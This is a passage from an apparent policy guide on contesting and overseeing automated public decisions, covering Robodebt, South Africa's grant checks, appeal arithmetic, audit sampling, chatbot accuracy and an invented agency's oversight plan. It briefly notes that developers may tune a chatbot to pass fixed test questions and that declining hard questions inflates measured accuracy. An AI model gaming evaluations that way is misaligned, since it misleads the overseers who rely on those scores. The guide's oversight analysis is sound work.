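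People had a right of appeal, and some used it successfully. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit cases set aside debts based on averaging. The department complied in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It also chose not to take the rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would normally have been public. Each successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it, while the same faulty method affected hundreds of thousands of people.

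The department stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, and the government announced refunds the following May. In June 2026 a court approved the largest class action settlement in Australian history. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government is preparing a general law on automated decisions in response to the royal commission.

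### South Africa's automated means test

In South Africa, the appeal process for the Social Relief of Distress grant excluded the evidence that claimants needed. The grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with little or no income. The government created it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and about 8 million people now receive it. Since 2022, people have had to apply online.

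The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses automated checks of government databases and bank accounts to means-test applicants. A person could fail because an unemployment insurance or student aid database still listed them long after they had left the scheme. They could also fail if more than R624 entered their bank account in a month, whatever the money was for. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the money might have been a loan or received for someone else.

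Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but the regulations said that they "may not" submit evidence that they had not given SASSA when they applied. The application form had no place for extra documents. Someone rejected for holding a neighbour's money could therefore appeal, but could not submit documents to show that the money was the neighbour's.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the Pretoria High Court. Judge Twala (2025) ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government was using these checks to reduce the number of recipients. The ruling struck down the online-only rule and the provisions for database checks and bank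 verification. It defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and opened up appeals by deleting the word "not" from "may not".

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that counsel for SASSA warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace the automated process, which covers about 15 million people. The warning has some merit, because spending five minutes a month on each of them would take 1.25 million hours, the work of about 9,000 full-time officials.

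But the objection does not justify the ban on new evidence, because somebody would have to read a bank statement only when an applicant appealed. Counsel also argued that people wrongly excluded because of outdated databases could appeal and correct their information, but the government had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process did not allow further evidence and needed to be broader. The appeal judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at SASSA's offices. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

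Nobody has established how many eligible people the checks exclude. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers put the database error rate at 33% and say that 99% of appeals fail. The High Court judgment records a similar estimate of 35%, which researchers based partly on officials' remarks that the unemployment data were one to two years old. The judge did not adopt that figure but found that the inaccuracies excluded many people entitled to the grant.

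### Whether appeals can replace prior review

Other agencies could argue, as SASSA does, that software can make decisions because anyone it treats wrongly can appeal. Claimants often know things that are not in the file, and officials spend time only on disputed decisions. Cohen and colleagues' proposal to use people only on appeal is attractive for the same reasons.

The weak point is the number of people who appeal. At the benefits agency, suppose 10% of the 3,000 people wrongly refused do so and 70% of them win:

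3,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 210.

The other 2,790 people wrongly refused get nothing. Under the earlier assumptions, review before the decision corrected 1,800 errors. For appeals to correct as many at the same success rate, 86% of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal.

An appeal rate of about 10% is realistic for at least one large programme. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, insurers often decide in advance whether to pay for treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of the refusals appealed, or roughly one in ten of all refusals. Doctors can help with these appeals and know how the system works, so benefit claimants acting alone might well appeal less often.

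People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win by supplying documents that were missing the first time, so it does not follow that 82% of all the refusals were wrong. South Africa's 99% failure rate does not show that its refusals were right either, since appellants could not submit the evidence most likely to change the result. Only an audit of a sample of unchallenged refusals can show how many of them are wrong.

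An average appeal rate also does not show who benefits. Suppose half of the 3,000 people have a relative or adviser to help them, and 18% of this half appeal, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall rate is still 10%, but with the same 70% success rate, 189 of the 210 corrections go to people who had help. A wrong refusal may also do the most harm to people without help.

Appeals work better when added to prior review. If officials first correct 1,800 errors, and the remaining 1,200 people appeal and win at the same rates, another 84 get their money. Those claimants can supply facts that are not in the file, but they still go without the money until they win.

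### AI help with appeals

One reply is that appeal rates are low because appealing is hard, and AI is making it easier. An assistant could explain a refusal letter, list the documents to find and draft the appeal in minutes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues more broadly that AI could make government decisions much easier for outsiders to understand and question. This is a prediction, and there is no measurement behind it of how AI has affected appeals.

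Suppose AI help raises the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 10% to 40%, and their success rate from 70% to 80%. Appeals would then correct 960 errors instead of 210, still well short of the 1,800 that prior review corrected.

People the agency was right to refuse can use the same assistants. If 40% of them also appeal, the agency receives 12,000 appeals a year instead of 3,000. At two hours each, these take 24,000 hours, more than twice as long as reading all 30,000 refusals before they took effect. If the agency has staff for only 3,000 appeals a year, it ends the year with 9,000 waiting, which is three years' work. A claimant with a good case could wait far longer than before AI made it easy to appeal.

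The strain would be much smaller if assistants gave honest advice about weak cases. If 40% of the wrongly refused appealed but only 5% of the rightly refused did, there would be 2,550 appeals, fewer than at the start, and they would take officials about 5,100 hours. Each correction would take a little over five hours, about the same as under prior review. But when an appeal costs nothing and takes five minutes, even people who expect to lose have little reason not to try.

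Agencies could also use AI to handle the extra work. It could pick out simple factual disputes, such as whether a payslip was weekly or monthly, so that an official could settle them quickly without a full appeal. Letting software reject appeals would be riskier, because if it relied on the same outdated database as the first decision, it would probably repeat the error. AI help also does little for the people the South African judges asked about, who cannot afford a phone.

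## Monitoring a service after launch

Reviewers and appeal bodies look at claims one at a time, so they can miss a fault that shows up only across many claims. When an official at the benefits agency reads 22 proposed refusals a day, about two are wrong. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, about three are wrong. Few people would notice the difference, although the system would be getting another 1,500 refusals wrong each year. An agency that regularly measures the whole service is more likely to notice.

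### Faults that single cases hide

Some faults affect a single group. If 600 of the 30,000 refusals went to seasonal workers and a fifth of those were wrong, the same official would see one such error about every 11 working days and have little reason to connect it to the last one.

Other faults build up slowly. A system trained on old claims may become less accurate as more people take casual work, or when parliament changes what counts as income and nobody updates the software. Engineers call this "drift". GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists it as a concern with the AI that federal agencies buy.

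A supplier can also change the model overnight. An agency can check for this by rerunning a fixed set of old claims after each update. Some results will differ even if the model hasn't changed. Yorke ran one unchanged set-up five times on the same 1,200 parliamentary questions, and pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.8% of the labels. If about 3% of an agency's results normally differ between runs and 12% differ after an update, someone should find out why before the new version decides any claims.

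Comparing accuracy alone would not be enough, because an update could leave the agency's error rate at 10% while changing which people it wrongly refuses. Yorke's eight versions were about equally accurate, but on 24% of the questions at least two of them gave different labels. The agency also has to know when the model has been updated, so its contract should require notice and let it stay on a dated version.

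### Auditing a sample of decisions

The most direct measure is the error rate in an audit sample, which experts decide afresh. The 95% margin of error for a sample of 400 refusals, if 10% are wrong, is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03.

An audit of 400 files that finds 40 errors puts the true error rate at roughly 7% to 13%. If an expert needs an hour for each file, the audit takes 400 hours.

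The margin of error depends mainly on how many cases the experts read, and much less on their share of the total. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. At the benefits agency, a 10% sample would be 3,000 refusals, with a margin of about one percentage point, which is probably more precision than the agency needs. In a small scheme with 200 refusals a year, it would be 20 files, with a margin of about 13 points.

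Detecting a change takes a larger sample, because the estimates before and after the change are both uncertain. To tell a rise from 10% to 15%, the number of refusals the agency must audit in each period is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. With only 400 refusals in each period, it would miss the rise more than four times in ten.

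An audit can only find errors that its experts recognize. If they apply the same faulty rule as the system, as investigators in Michigan did when they averaged wages, they will find almost no errors. If they see the system's decision before making their own, automation bias may lead them to agree with it, so the agency should hide it from them. They also can't see facts that are missing from the file, so the true error rate is probably higher than the measured one. Calling some of the claimants in the sample would help show how much higher.

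The agency should report error rates for refusals and approvals separately, because an overall rate of 4% hides the 10% rate among refusals. The EDPS recommends sampling both kinds of outcome. Wrong approvals are rarer, though, so an audit of 400 approvals would find only about six errors.

### Error rates in small groups

A random sample of 400 refusals would include only about eight seasonal workers. Even if a fifth of this group's refusals were wrong, there is a one in six chance that the audit would find no errors among those eight:

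0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

The agency therefore has to oversample, meaning that it deliberately draws more cases from the small group. If it audits 200 refusals of seasonal workers and 400 of everyone else, it can estimate the seasonal workers' error rate to within about five points. It must then weight the results. The combined sample would contain about 79 errors in 600 files, or 13%, because seasonal workers make up a third of the sample but only 2% of refusals. Weighting each group by its real share brings the estimate back to 10%:

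0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 9.8% ≈ 10%.

Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If the agency tests 20 groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one even if the system treats every group alike. It is better to choose the groups beforehand and repeat the audit for any group that looks badly treated. This will be difficult for some groups because many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability. Error rates also leave out anyone who gave up before finishing an application.

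The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a facial recognition system that the province bought to check the identity of people registering for online services. The supplier tested it on 214 people in 2022 and said in its own report that the group was too small. A representative sample of that size would include about 11 people from a minority making up 5% of the population. The ministry did not challenge the test results, and at the time of the audit it had no plan to test more representative groups or to monitor bias after launch.

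### Figures the agency already has

Audits are expensive, so agencies often rely on figures that their staff collect anyway. These figures are cheap and quick to obtain, but a problem can make any of them look good.

An override rate of 2% at the benefits agency could mean that 2% of the system's refusals are wrong and officials catch them all, or that 10% are wrong and officials catch a fifth of them. An audit of the refusals that officials confirmed would distinguish the two cases, since it would find almost no errors in the first and an error rate of about 8% in the second. A high override rate is also a concern. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, its design is deficient and it should not be in production.

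The Australian Taxation Office uses a related figure, the strike rate, for two models that pick out work expense claims for officers to review. The strike rate is the share of completed reviews in which an officer adjusted at least one claim. In July 2024 it was 97.9% for one model and 99.6% for the other. The Australian National Audit Office found that the tax office's regular reports left out the baseline from before the models, so readers could not see how much the models had helped. The strike rate also leaves out bad claims that the models missed. If officers tend to defer to a model, its strike rate will be high even when the model is wrong.

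Appeals come from a small, unrepresentative group of claimants, often months after the decision. They may increase because decisions have become worse, or because the agency has started writing clearer refusal letters. The agency can also easily lower its overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, without making better decisions. Suppose 300 people appeal and 210 would win, a rate of 70%. If the agency concedes the 150 strongest cases before the hearing, 60 of the remaining 150 appeals succeed and the official rate drops to 40%. The reasons for appeals are more useful than their number or success rate. Thirty successful appeals about the same payslip format would probably justify an immediate check.

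People mostly complain about problems they can see. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that complaints about the tax agency's telephone service have risen by 145% since 2021–22. Callers notice long waits, and in 2024–25 only 18% reached an agent within 15 minutes. Wrong answers are harder to notice, and a caller who gets one may not find out until the tax bill arrives, if at all. The auditors made 167 test calls and found that agents answered general questions about individual tax accurately only 17% of the time.

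An average delay can hide a few very long ones. If an agency decides 95% of claims in two days and the other 5% in 90 days, the average is 6.4 days. Counting only finished claims makes the figure look even better, because it leaves out people still waiting. An agency can also improve its results by changing the target. The Canada Revenue Agency used to aim to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, but since 2019–20 its target has been 65% within 15 minutes. It met the easier target in only one of the next six years.

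The number of recorded incidents depends on whether staff have somewhere to report them and are willing to do so. More than 2,000 staff at the Australian Taxation Office use approved generative AI tools. By December 2024 the office knew of six breaches of its policy on these tools, all reported by the officers responsible, and there may well have been others. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department's health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks of generative AI (VA OIG, 2026), so a low incident count from that service would be little evidence that few incidents had occurred.

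### Scoring a chatbot's answers

An audit can usually classify a refusal as right or wrong. A chatbot's answer has no single correct version and may be accurate but incomplete. For example, a chatbot could explain how to appeal but omit the deadline, and the claimant could lose the chance to appeal. Scorers have to judge, among other things, whether official guidance supports each statement, whether the answer leaves out something the user needs, and whether the chatbot should have declined to answer. Canada's auditors scored the human agents on accuracy and completeness separately. For questions about benefits, 56% of the answers were accurate, but only 33% were complete.

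Experts sometimes disagree about an answer, so two of them should independently score some of the same answers. If they often disagree, a small change in the average score means little. Software can score far more answers than people can, but the agency needs to compare the software's scores with the experts' and repeat the comparison whenever the scoring software changes.

Small tests are easy to misread, as happened with the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Unpublished, 2025) reports that the auditor general said Charlie gave wrong answers 66% of the time. Her team had asked it six questions. Charlie got two right, while other public AI tools got five right. The result was a good reason to investigate, but six questions were too few to establish how often Charlie was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy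 runs from about 4% to 78%.

The Canada Revenue Agency introduced a generative version of its chatbot, Charlie, in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that this version scored about 90% in tests before release, and that the agency said it could not confirm real-world accuracy without reviewing every interaction. It does not need to review them all, because experts could estimate the accuracy to within about three percentage points by scoring 400 randomly chosen answers, even though Charlie has received more than 18 million questions.

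A sample of this size would often miss rare but serious errors. If one answer in 1,000 gives a dangerously wrong deadline, a sample of 400 has only a one in three chance of including one. An agency should therefore also search its logs for subjects on which errors could do serious harm, and regularly ask the chatbot test questions worded as the public would word them. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) quotes the VA inspector general on medical studies in which the way users phrased their instructions played a critical role in errors. The agency needs to change its test questions from time to time, or developers may tune the chatbot to pass them.

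A chatbot's measured accuracy can rise because it declines difficult questions. In Yorke's experiment, dropping the questions on which the eight versions disagreed raised measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An agency should publish the share of questions its chatbot answers alongside its accuracy, because people who get no answer still need help.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

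An agency should set limits before launch, because if it waits for bad results before deciding what counts as bad, it will be tempted to explain them away. For example, the benefits agency could audit 400 refusals each quarter and pause automated refusals if more than 52 are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 10%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. If the rate rises to 15%, the first audit detects it about 85% of the time. The agency needs fewer than the 680 refusals required to compare two estimates because it is comparing one estimate with a fixed limit.

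A quarterly audit is slow, though. At an error rate of 15%, the system would wrongly refuse about 375 extra people before the quarter ended. The agency also needs a faster signal, such as the daily refusal rate. It decides about 400 claims each working day and refuses about 120. Chance alone would almost never push daily refusals above 160. If an update made the system refuse everyone with a new type of payslip, the agency could therefore probably detect the problem within a day, provided enough claimants had one. The refusal rate cannot show whether the refusals are wrong, but an unexplained jump is reason enough to investigate.

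Someone has to be able to act on these signals at once. The EDPS recommends giving the operators who supervise a system "stop-the-line" authority, so that they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The agency should also name one senior official, with a deputy, who can pause the service and decide when it restarts, because a committee that meets monthly is too slow. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes a clear response plan as an important option that teams often overlook.

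The power to pause a service is of little use without a fallback. If officials had to decide all 400 claims a day at 20 minutes each, the agency would need about 18 officials. An agency that has already let those officials go may feel unable to pause it. A cheaper fallback is to keep automatic approvals, if they still seem reliable, and have five or six officials decide only the proposed refusals. Returning to an earlier version of the software may be cheaper still, if the agency has kept a copy and the supplier still supports it.

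Pausing the system does not help people whose claims have already been refused. If the fault began with an update six weeks ago, any of the about 3,500 claims the agency has refused since then may have been refused wrongly. If the agency recorded the software version and inputs for each decision, it can search for the affected payslip format and reopen those cases. Otherwise, officials may have to reread all 3,500 files, which would take over 1,100 hours. Records are easy to lose, as Yorke found when somebody deleted the cloud environment that stored the raw outputs of the original experiment. An agency that lost its decision records might never find everyone it owed money.

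### What the rules require

OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI and have people review it periodically, where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the context in which the agency uses it. Agencies must reassess a system after a significant modification, including an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. If a system is not performing well enough, the agency needs a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. The memorandum sets no sample size or error limit, and does not explicitly require agencies to reopen past cases.

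The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires departments to check a system's outcomes on a schedule. Amendments the Government of Canada proposed in November 2024 would also require them to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to correct problems. This list is better than most because it links measurement to action, but like the others, it leaves departments to set the limits.

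The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of a high-risk system between its provider and the organisation using it. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If that organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties. Six months may be too short for reopening cases, since some faults take longer to find. Benefits systems do not have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027.

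Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but let public bodies and suppliers make important choices about what to measure and what results are acceptable. This is partly sensible, since a chatbot and a benefits system need different limits. But it also lets an agency formally comply without deciding what result would lead it to stop the service.

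### Whether public bodies do it

Audits suggest that public bodies often launch AI services before monitoring is in place. The Australian National Audit Office examined 14 models that the tax office put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of them. The tax office had developed technical performance measures for only one, had no process for assessing drift, and did not regularly check the models for fairness. All 14 had been running for less than a year at the time of the audit, and the tax office had already told staff to start six-monthly reviews. It planned to have a full register and monitoring arrangements by December 2026.

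Ontario's auditor found a similar gap in how the province manages AI projects. The last stage of its approval process is supposed to track projects after senior officials endorse them, but the ministry had not set any roles, guidelines or timelines for this.

The American evidence is broader but weaker, because it relies on agencies' own reports. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems in the federal government's 2025 inventory. Agencies reported that monitoring was established for 40 of these and in progress for 87, and gave no answer for the other 318. A missing answer does not mean a system is unmonitored, and some of the systems may not have launched yet. In April 2026 the VA, which accounts for 215 of the 445, updated its own list by filling in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management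 deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Even a completed inventory field may be weak evidence that a system is being monitored. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to monitor them under M-25-21. The new classifications may have been right, since one of the systems managed records and two were general office assistants.

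The VA's chat tools are a more worrying case because clinical staff can use two general-purpose assistants for work involving patient information, yet the department had not classed either as high-impact. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) followed up the inspector general's earlier warning about patient safety. Nextgov reports that the inspector general recommended that the department evaluate the tools as high-impact, require safeguards, and add AI risks to its existing patient safety monitoring. The department agreed to these steps, and agreed in principle to a further recommendation to review how it oversees the tools.

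## Writing the plan for a high-risk service

A contestability and human oversight plan records who reviews decisions, how claimants can challenge them, what the agency measures and who can stop the system. The checklist that the EDPS published for EU institutions in May 2026 is a good guide to what the plan should contain, and the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond those institutions.

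The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of legal compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An agency can tick the box for training even if officials remember none of it. Where possible, the plan should set a result to measure, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that officials catch.

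### Whether to use the system at all

Human oversight cannot fix a system whose method is wrong, as Michigan's wage averaging showed. Like Green, the EDPS's 2025 paper suggests public approval before launch. According to the paper, organisations should also reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

To justify its system, the benefits agency would have to compare it with other ways of deciding claims faster, such as hiring more officials or redesigning a form that leads people to send the wrong payslip. It would also have to address the checklist's warning that a system should not be in production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. The checklist gives no figure for "frequent", but with one in ten proposed refusals wrong, the agency could hardly defend letting software refuse claims.

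The system's approvals are much more accurate, with about one in seventy wrong. The plan therefore lets the system approve claims alone and leaves every other claim to an official, much as Canada does with visas. The official sees the system's recommendation on those claims only after recording an initial decision. If audits find that officials' final decisions are no better than their initial ones, the agency should drop the recommendation.

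### The plan

The agency and the entries below are invented. The last column shows which entries Article 27 of the EU's AI Act would require in writing if the agency were in the EU.

| Item | Entry | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a claimant gets the benefit; 100,000 claims a year, every working day, under a three-year contract | (a), (b) |
| Legal basis | The benefits statute, which allows automatic approvals but leaves refusals to officials | Not listed |
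| People and harms | Claimants, especially seasonal workers and people behind on their rent; a wrong refusal can cost them their home | (c), (d) |
| Prior review | One official decides each of the 30,000 claims the system does not approve; two decide if a refusal would end an existing benefit or put the claimant's home at risk | (e) |
| Reviewers | Nine officials with the whole file, authority to decide against the system, five days' training a year and at most 18 files a day | (e), but not the caseload |
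| Notice and appeal | The letter gives the income figure, the payslip it came from and the system's part in the decision; free appeal within three months by phone, post or in person; a different official answers within 20 working days; existing benefits continue meanwhile | (f) for complaints |
| Records | Inputs, system version, recommendation, the official's first and final decisions, and reasons; kept for six years | Not listed |
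| Monitoring limits | Switch off recommendations if more than 52 of 400 audited in a quarter are wrong; pause automatic approvals if more than 10 of 400 audited in a year are wrong; investigate the same day if proposed refusals pass 160 | Not listed |
| Power to stop | Any reviewer can halt the system; the head of claims or a named deputy decides when it restarts | (e) |
| Fallback | Return to the previous version; otherwise officials decide urgent claims first, and anyone waiting more than ten working days gets a provisional payment | (f) |
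| Revision | 1 March and 1 September each year, and before any change to the system, the law or the claim form | Update when an element changes |

The six-year period for keeping records is based on the assumption that the agency can reclaim an overpayment for that long. Claimants may need the records for as long as the agency can demand money from them.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must describe:

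- (a) how the body will use the system in its work
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them
- (e) the human oversight measures
- (f) what the body will do if those risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

The public body must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when any of these elements changes. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must develop a template, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the main elements for one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets public bodies refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for benefits systems.

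Article 27 requires the agency to describe its oversight measures, but not how well they work. "Nine trained officials review refusals" might satisfy item (e) whether each official reads 18 files a day or 180. The agency should include the limits on caseload and errors anyway, because they would show a regulator the difference.

### Giving reviewers a fair chance

The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift. The agency sets a quota of 18 files, instead of the 22 that would fill a whole day, which leaves an hour and a half for breaks, calls to claimants and difficult cases. The checklist also recommends that officials do no other work while reviewing, and that they have "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or emotionally demanding.

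A quota has little effect if managers reward speed. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The plan therefore bans individual targets for the number of decisions or refusals. If the queue grows, the head of claims has to find more staff or change the plan.

Hiding the recommendation until the official has decided reduces automation bias, but the official still knows that the system did not approve the claim. The agency could weaken this clue by mixing in one ordinary claim for every ten that the system passes on, which would take another 1,250 hours a year. It might do so if audits show that officials refuse claims too readily.

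The checklist also recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers do not need. An official deciding whether a payslip is monthly does not need to know the claimant's ethnicity, and seeing it could lead to selective adherence. The agency's auditors do need such data to compare error rates between groups. Regulation 2026/1744 allows organisations using high-risk systems to process sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

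#### A second official for high-stakes cases

The checklist calls for more than one person to oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Read literally, this requirement covers every benefit refusal. The plan applies it only to the cases in which a refusal would do the most harm, about 3,000 a year.

The second official can check the first one's decision or decide without seeing it. The plan uses separate decisions because an official who sees a colleague's decision may defer to it.

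If 300 of the 3,000 proposed refusals are wrong and each official independently catches 60% of them, one official would catch 180 and at least one of two would catch 252. The two would also disagree in about 250 cases a year, including cases where one wrongly approves a claim, and a senior official would have to settle these. Even if the senior official is always right, the 72 extra corrections from adding a second official take about 19 hours of staff time each, compared with about seven hours for each of the first 180. This is a reason to depart from the checklist by keeping second decisions for people who could lose their home or existing income.

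#### Planted errors and days without the system

Airport security already uses planted errors. Software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted the weapon. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly recommends a "forced error mode" to test whether people trust a high-risk system too much.

The benefits agency plants 20 test files a month, based on past errors, including some that both the system and an official missed. No real claimant depends on the result. Over a year, the 240 files are enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points. Each official sees only about 27 of them, too few to rank staff fairly, so the plan uses individual results for training, not discipline. Punishing missed errors could also lead officials to overturn correct refusals to be safe.

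According to the European Commission's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work that those workers will be subject to. Whether or not this duty covers planted files, the agency should tell staff about the files in advance, because secretly testing their performance would make it harder for staff to trust the rest of the plan.

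The checklist also recommends periodically testing how staff decide without the system. Each reviewer at the agency spends one day a quarter on ordinary claims that the system has not processed. Reviewers normally see only claims the system would refuse, so this gives them practice with the straightforward approvals they would have to handle if the system stopped.

Training should include real failures. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to failures during training reduced automation bias. The agency must also reconsider its training and review procedures after each system update, because officials trained to spot misread payslips may miss a new fault in how the system counts savings.

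### Halting the system

Reviewers may be the first to notice a fault, but halting a whole service is frightening for a junior official. To make the EDPS's "stop-the-line" authority usable, the plan lets a reviewer halt the system with a short note, and the head of claims must reply in writing by the end of the next working day. A halt made in good faith cannot count against the reviewer's pay, appraisal or promotion, even if there was no fault.

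A false alarm does little harm. If the system stops for a day, about 280 people wait a day longer for approval, and the system can clear their claims when it restarts. Restarting too soon could do much more harm, so the plan gives that decision to the head of claims.

If only the recommendations are at fault, the agency can switch them off and carry on, since officials decide those claims anyway. Automatic approvals are harder to replace. The team has about 14 posts, and about 12 people are at work on an average day. If all 12 decided 18 claims each, they would handle about 220 of the day's 400 claims, and the queue would grow by about 180 a day. Appeals and audits would also stop. The provisional payments give claimants some protection, but the agency would need extra staff if the halt lasted more than a week or two.

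After any serious failure, the checklist calls for a root cause analysis instead of a search for somebody to blame. Before it considers disciplining a reviewer who missed 15 wrong refusals in a day, the agency should check how many files the reviewer had to read and whether the screen showed the payslip clearly.

### What the supplier must provide

Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system (the "provider") must make oversight possible, and the public body must appoint competent people to carry it out. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the public body must also follow the supplier's instructions and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative. AESIA adds that the public body should run acceptance tests before launch, and that the supplier's work continues once the system is in use.

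These duties leave much of the detail to the contract. The benefits agency's plan depends on terms such as these:

- **Records:** the supplier provides the inputs, output and system version for every claim, in a form the agency can search and keep after the contract ends.
- **Override and stop:** officials can change any result, and the agency can halt the system, without the supplier's help.
- **Changes:** the supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and supports the previous version for six months as a fallback.
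- **Test functions:** the system can hide its recommendation until an official decides, and can accept planted files.
- **Access:** auditors can test the system, and the supplier cannot use trade secrecy to stop the agency giving claimants the figures behind a decision.

The agency should agree these terms before signing, because it will have less bargaining power once it depends on the system. If the supplier refused to give notice of model changes, for example, the agency would have to run its test claims every day to detect them.

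The supplier may depend on another company's model and be unable to promise notice of changes that it isn't told about. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply with the Act, with an exception for some free and open-source components. The agency should ask whether that agreement covers model changes.

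A public body can also become the provider by accident. If the benefits agency buys a general office assistant and starts using it to assess claims, it takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The original supplier must normally help with documentation, known faults and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the agency could have little of the information it needs to meet its duties.

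#### The draft European standard

A European standard, prEN 18229-3, should eventually make these duties more specific. Older guides refer to prEN 18229-1, but human oversight has since moved from part 1 to part 3. The May draft of part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft of part 3 in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October.

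The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and functions that let people disregard, override or reverse an output. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British edition, is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

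The draft does not bind the agency and may change, but the agency can already use it in negotiations. For example, it could ask the supplier how quickly someone must react to each kind of fault. If claimants receive a refusal letter the next morning, an alert in a weekly report comes too late.

### What the plan costs

On the assumptions used here, the plan takes about 23,200 staff hours a year, or 14 full-time posts of 1,650 hours:

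| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| First decision on 30,000 claims, at 18 a day | 12,500 |
| Second decision on 3,000 high-stakes claims | 1,250 |
| Settling 250 disagreements, at 30 minutes each | 125 |
| About 2,750 appeals, at two hours each | 5,500 |
| Auditing 1,600 proposed refusals and 400 approvals, at an hour each | 2,000 |
| Training, planted errors and days without the system | 980 |
| Monitoring, records and reports | 800 |
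| Total | 23,155 |

The workload quota alone adds 2,500 hours to the 10,000 that officials need to read the 30,000 files. Even so, the system saves a lot of work. Without it, officials would need about 41,700 hours to decide all 100,000 claims at the same pace, plus time for appeals. The saving comes from automatic approvals, so the agency does not need to rush refusals to make the system worthwhile.

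### If the agency has half the reviewers

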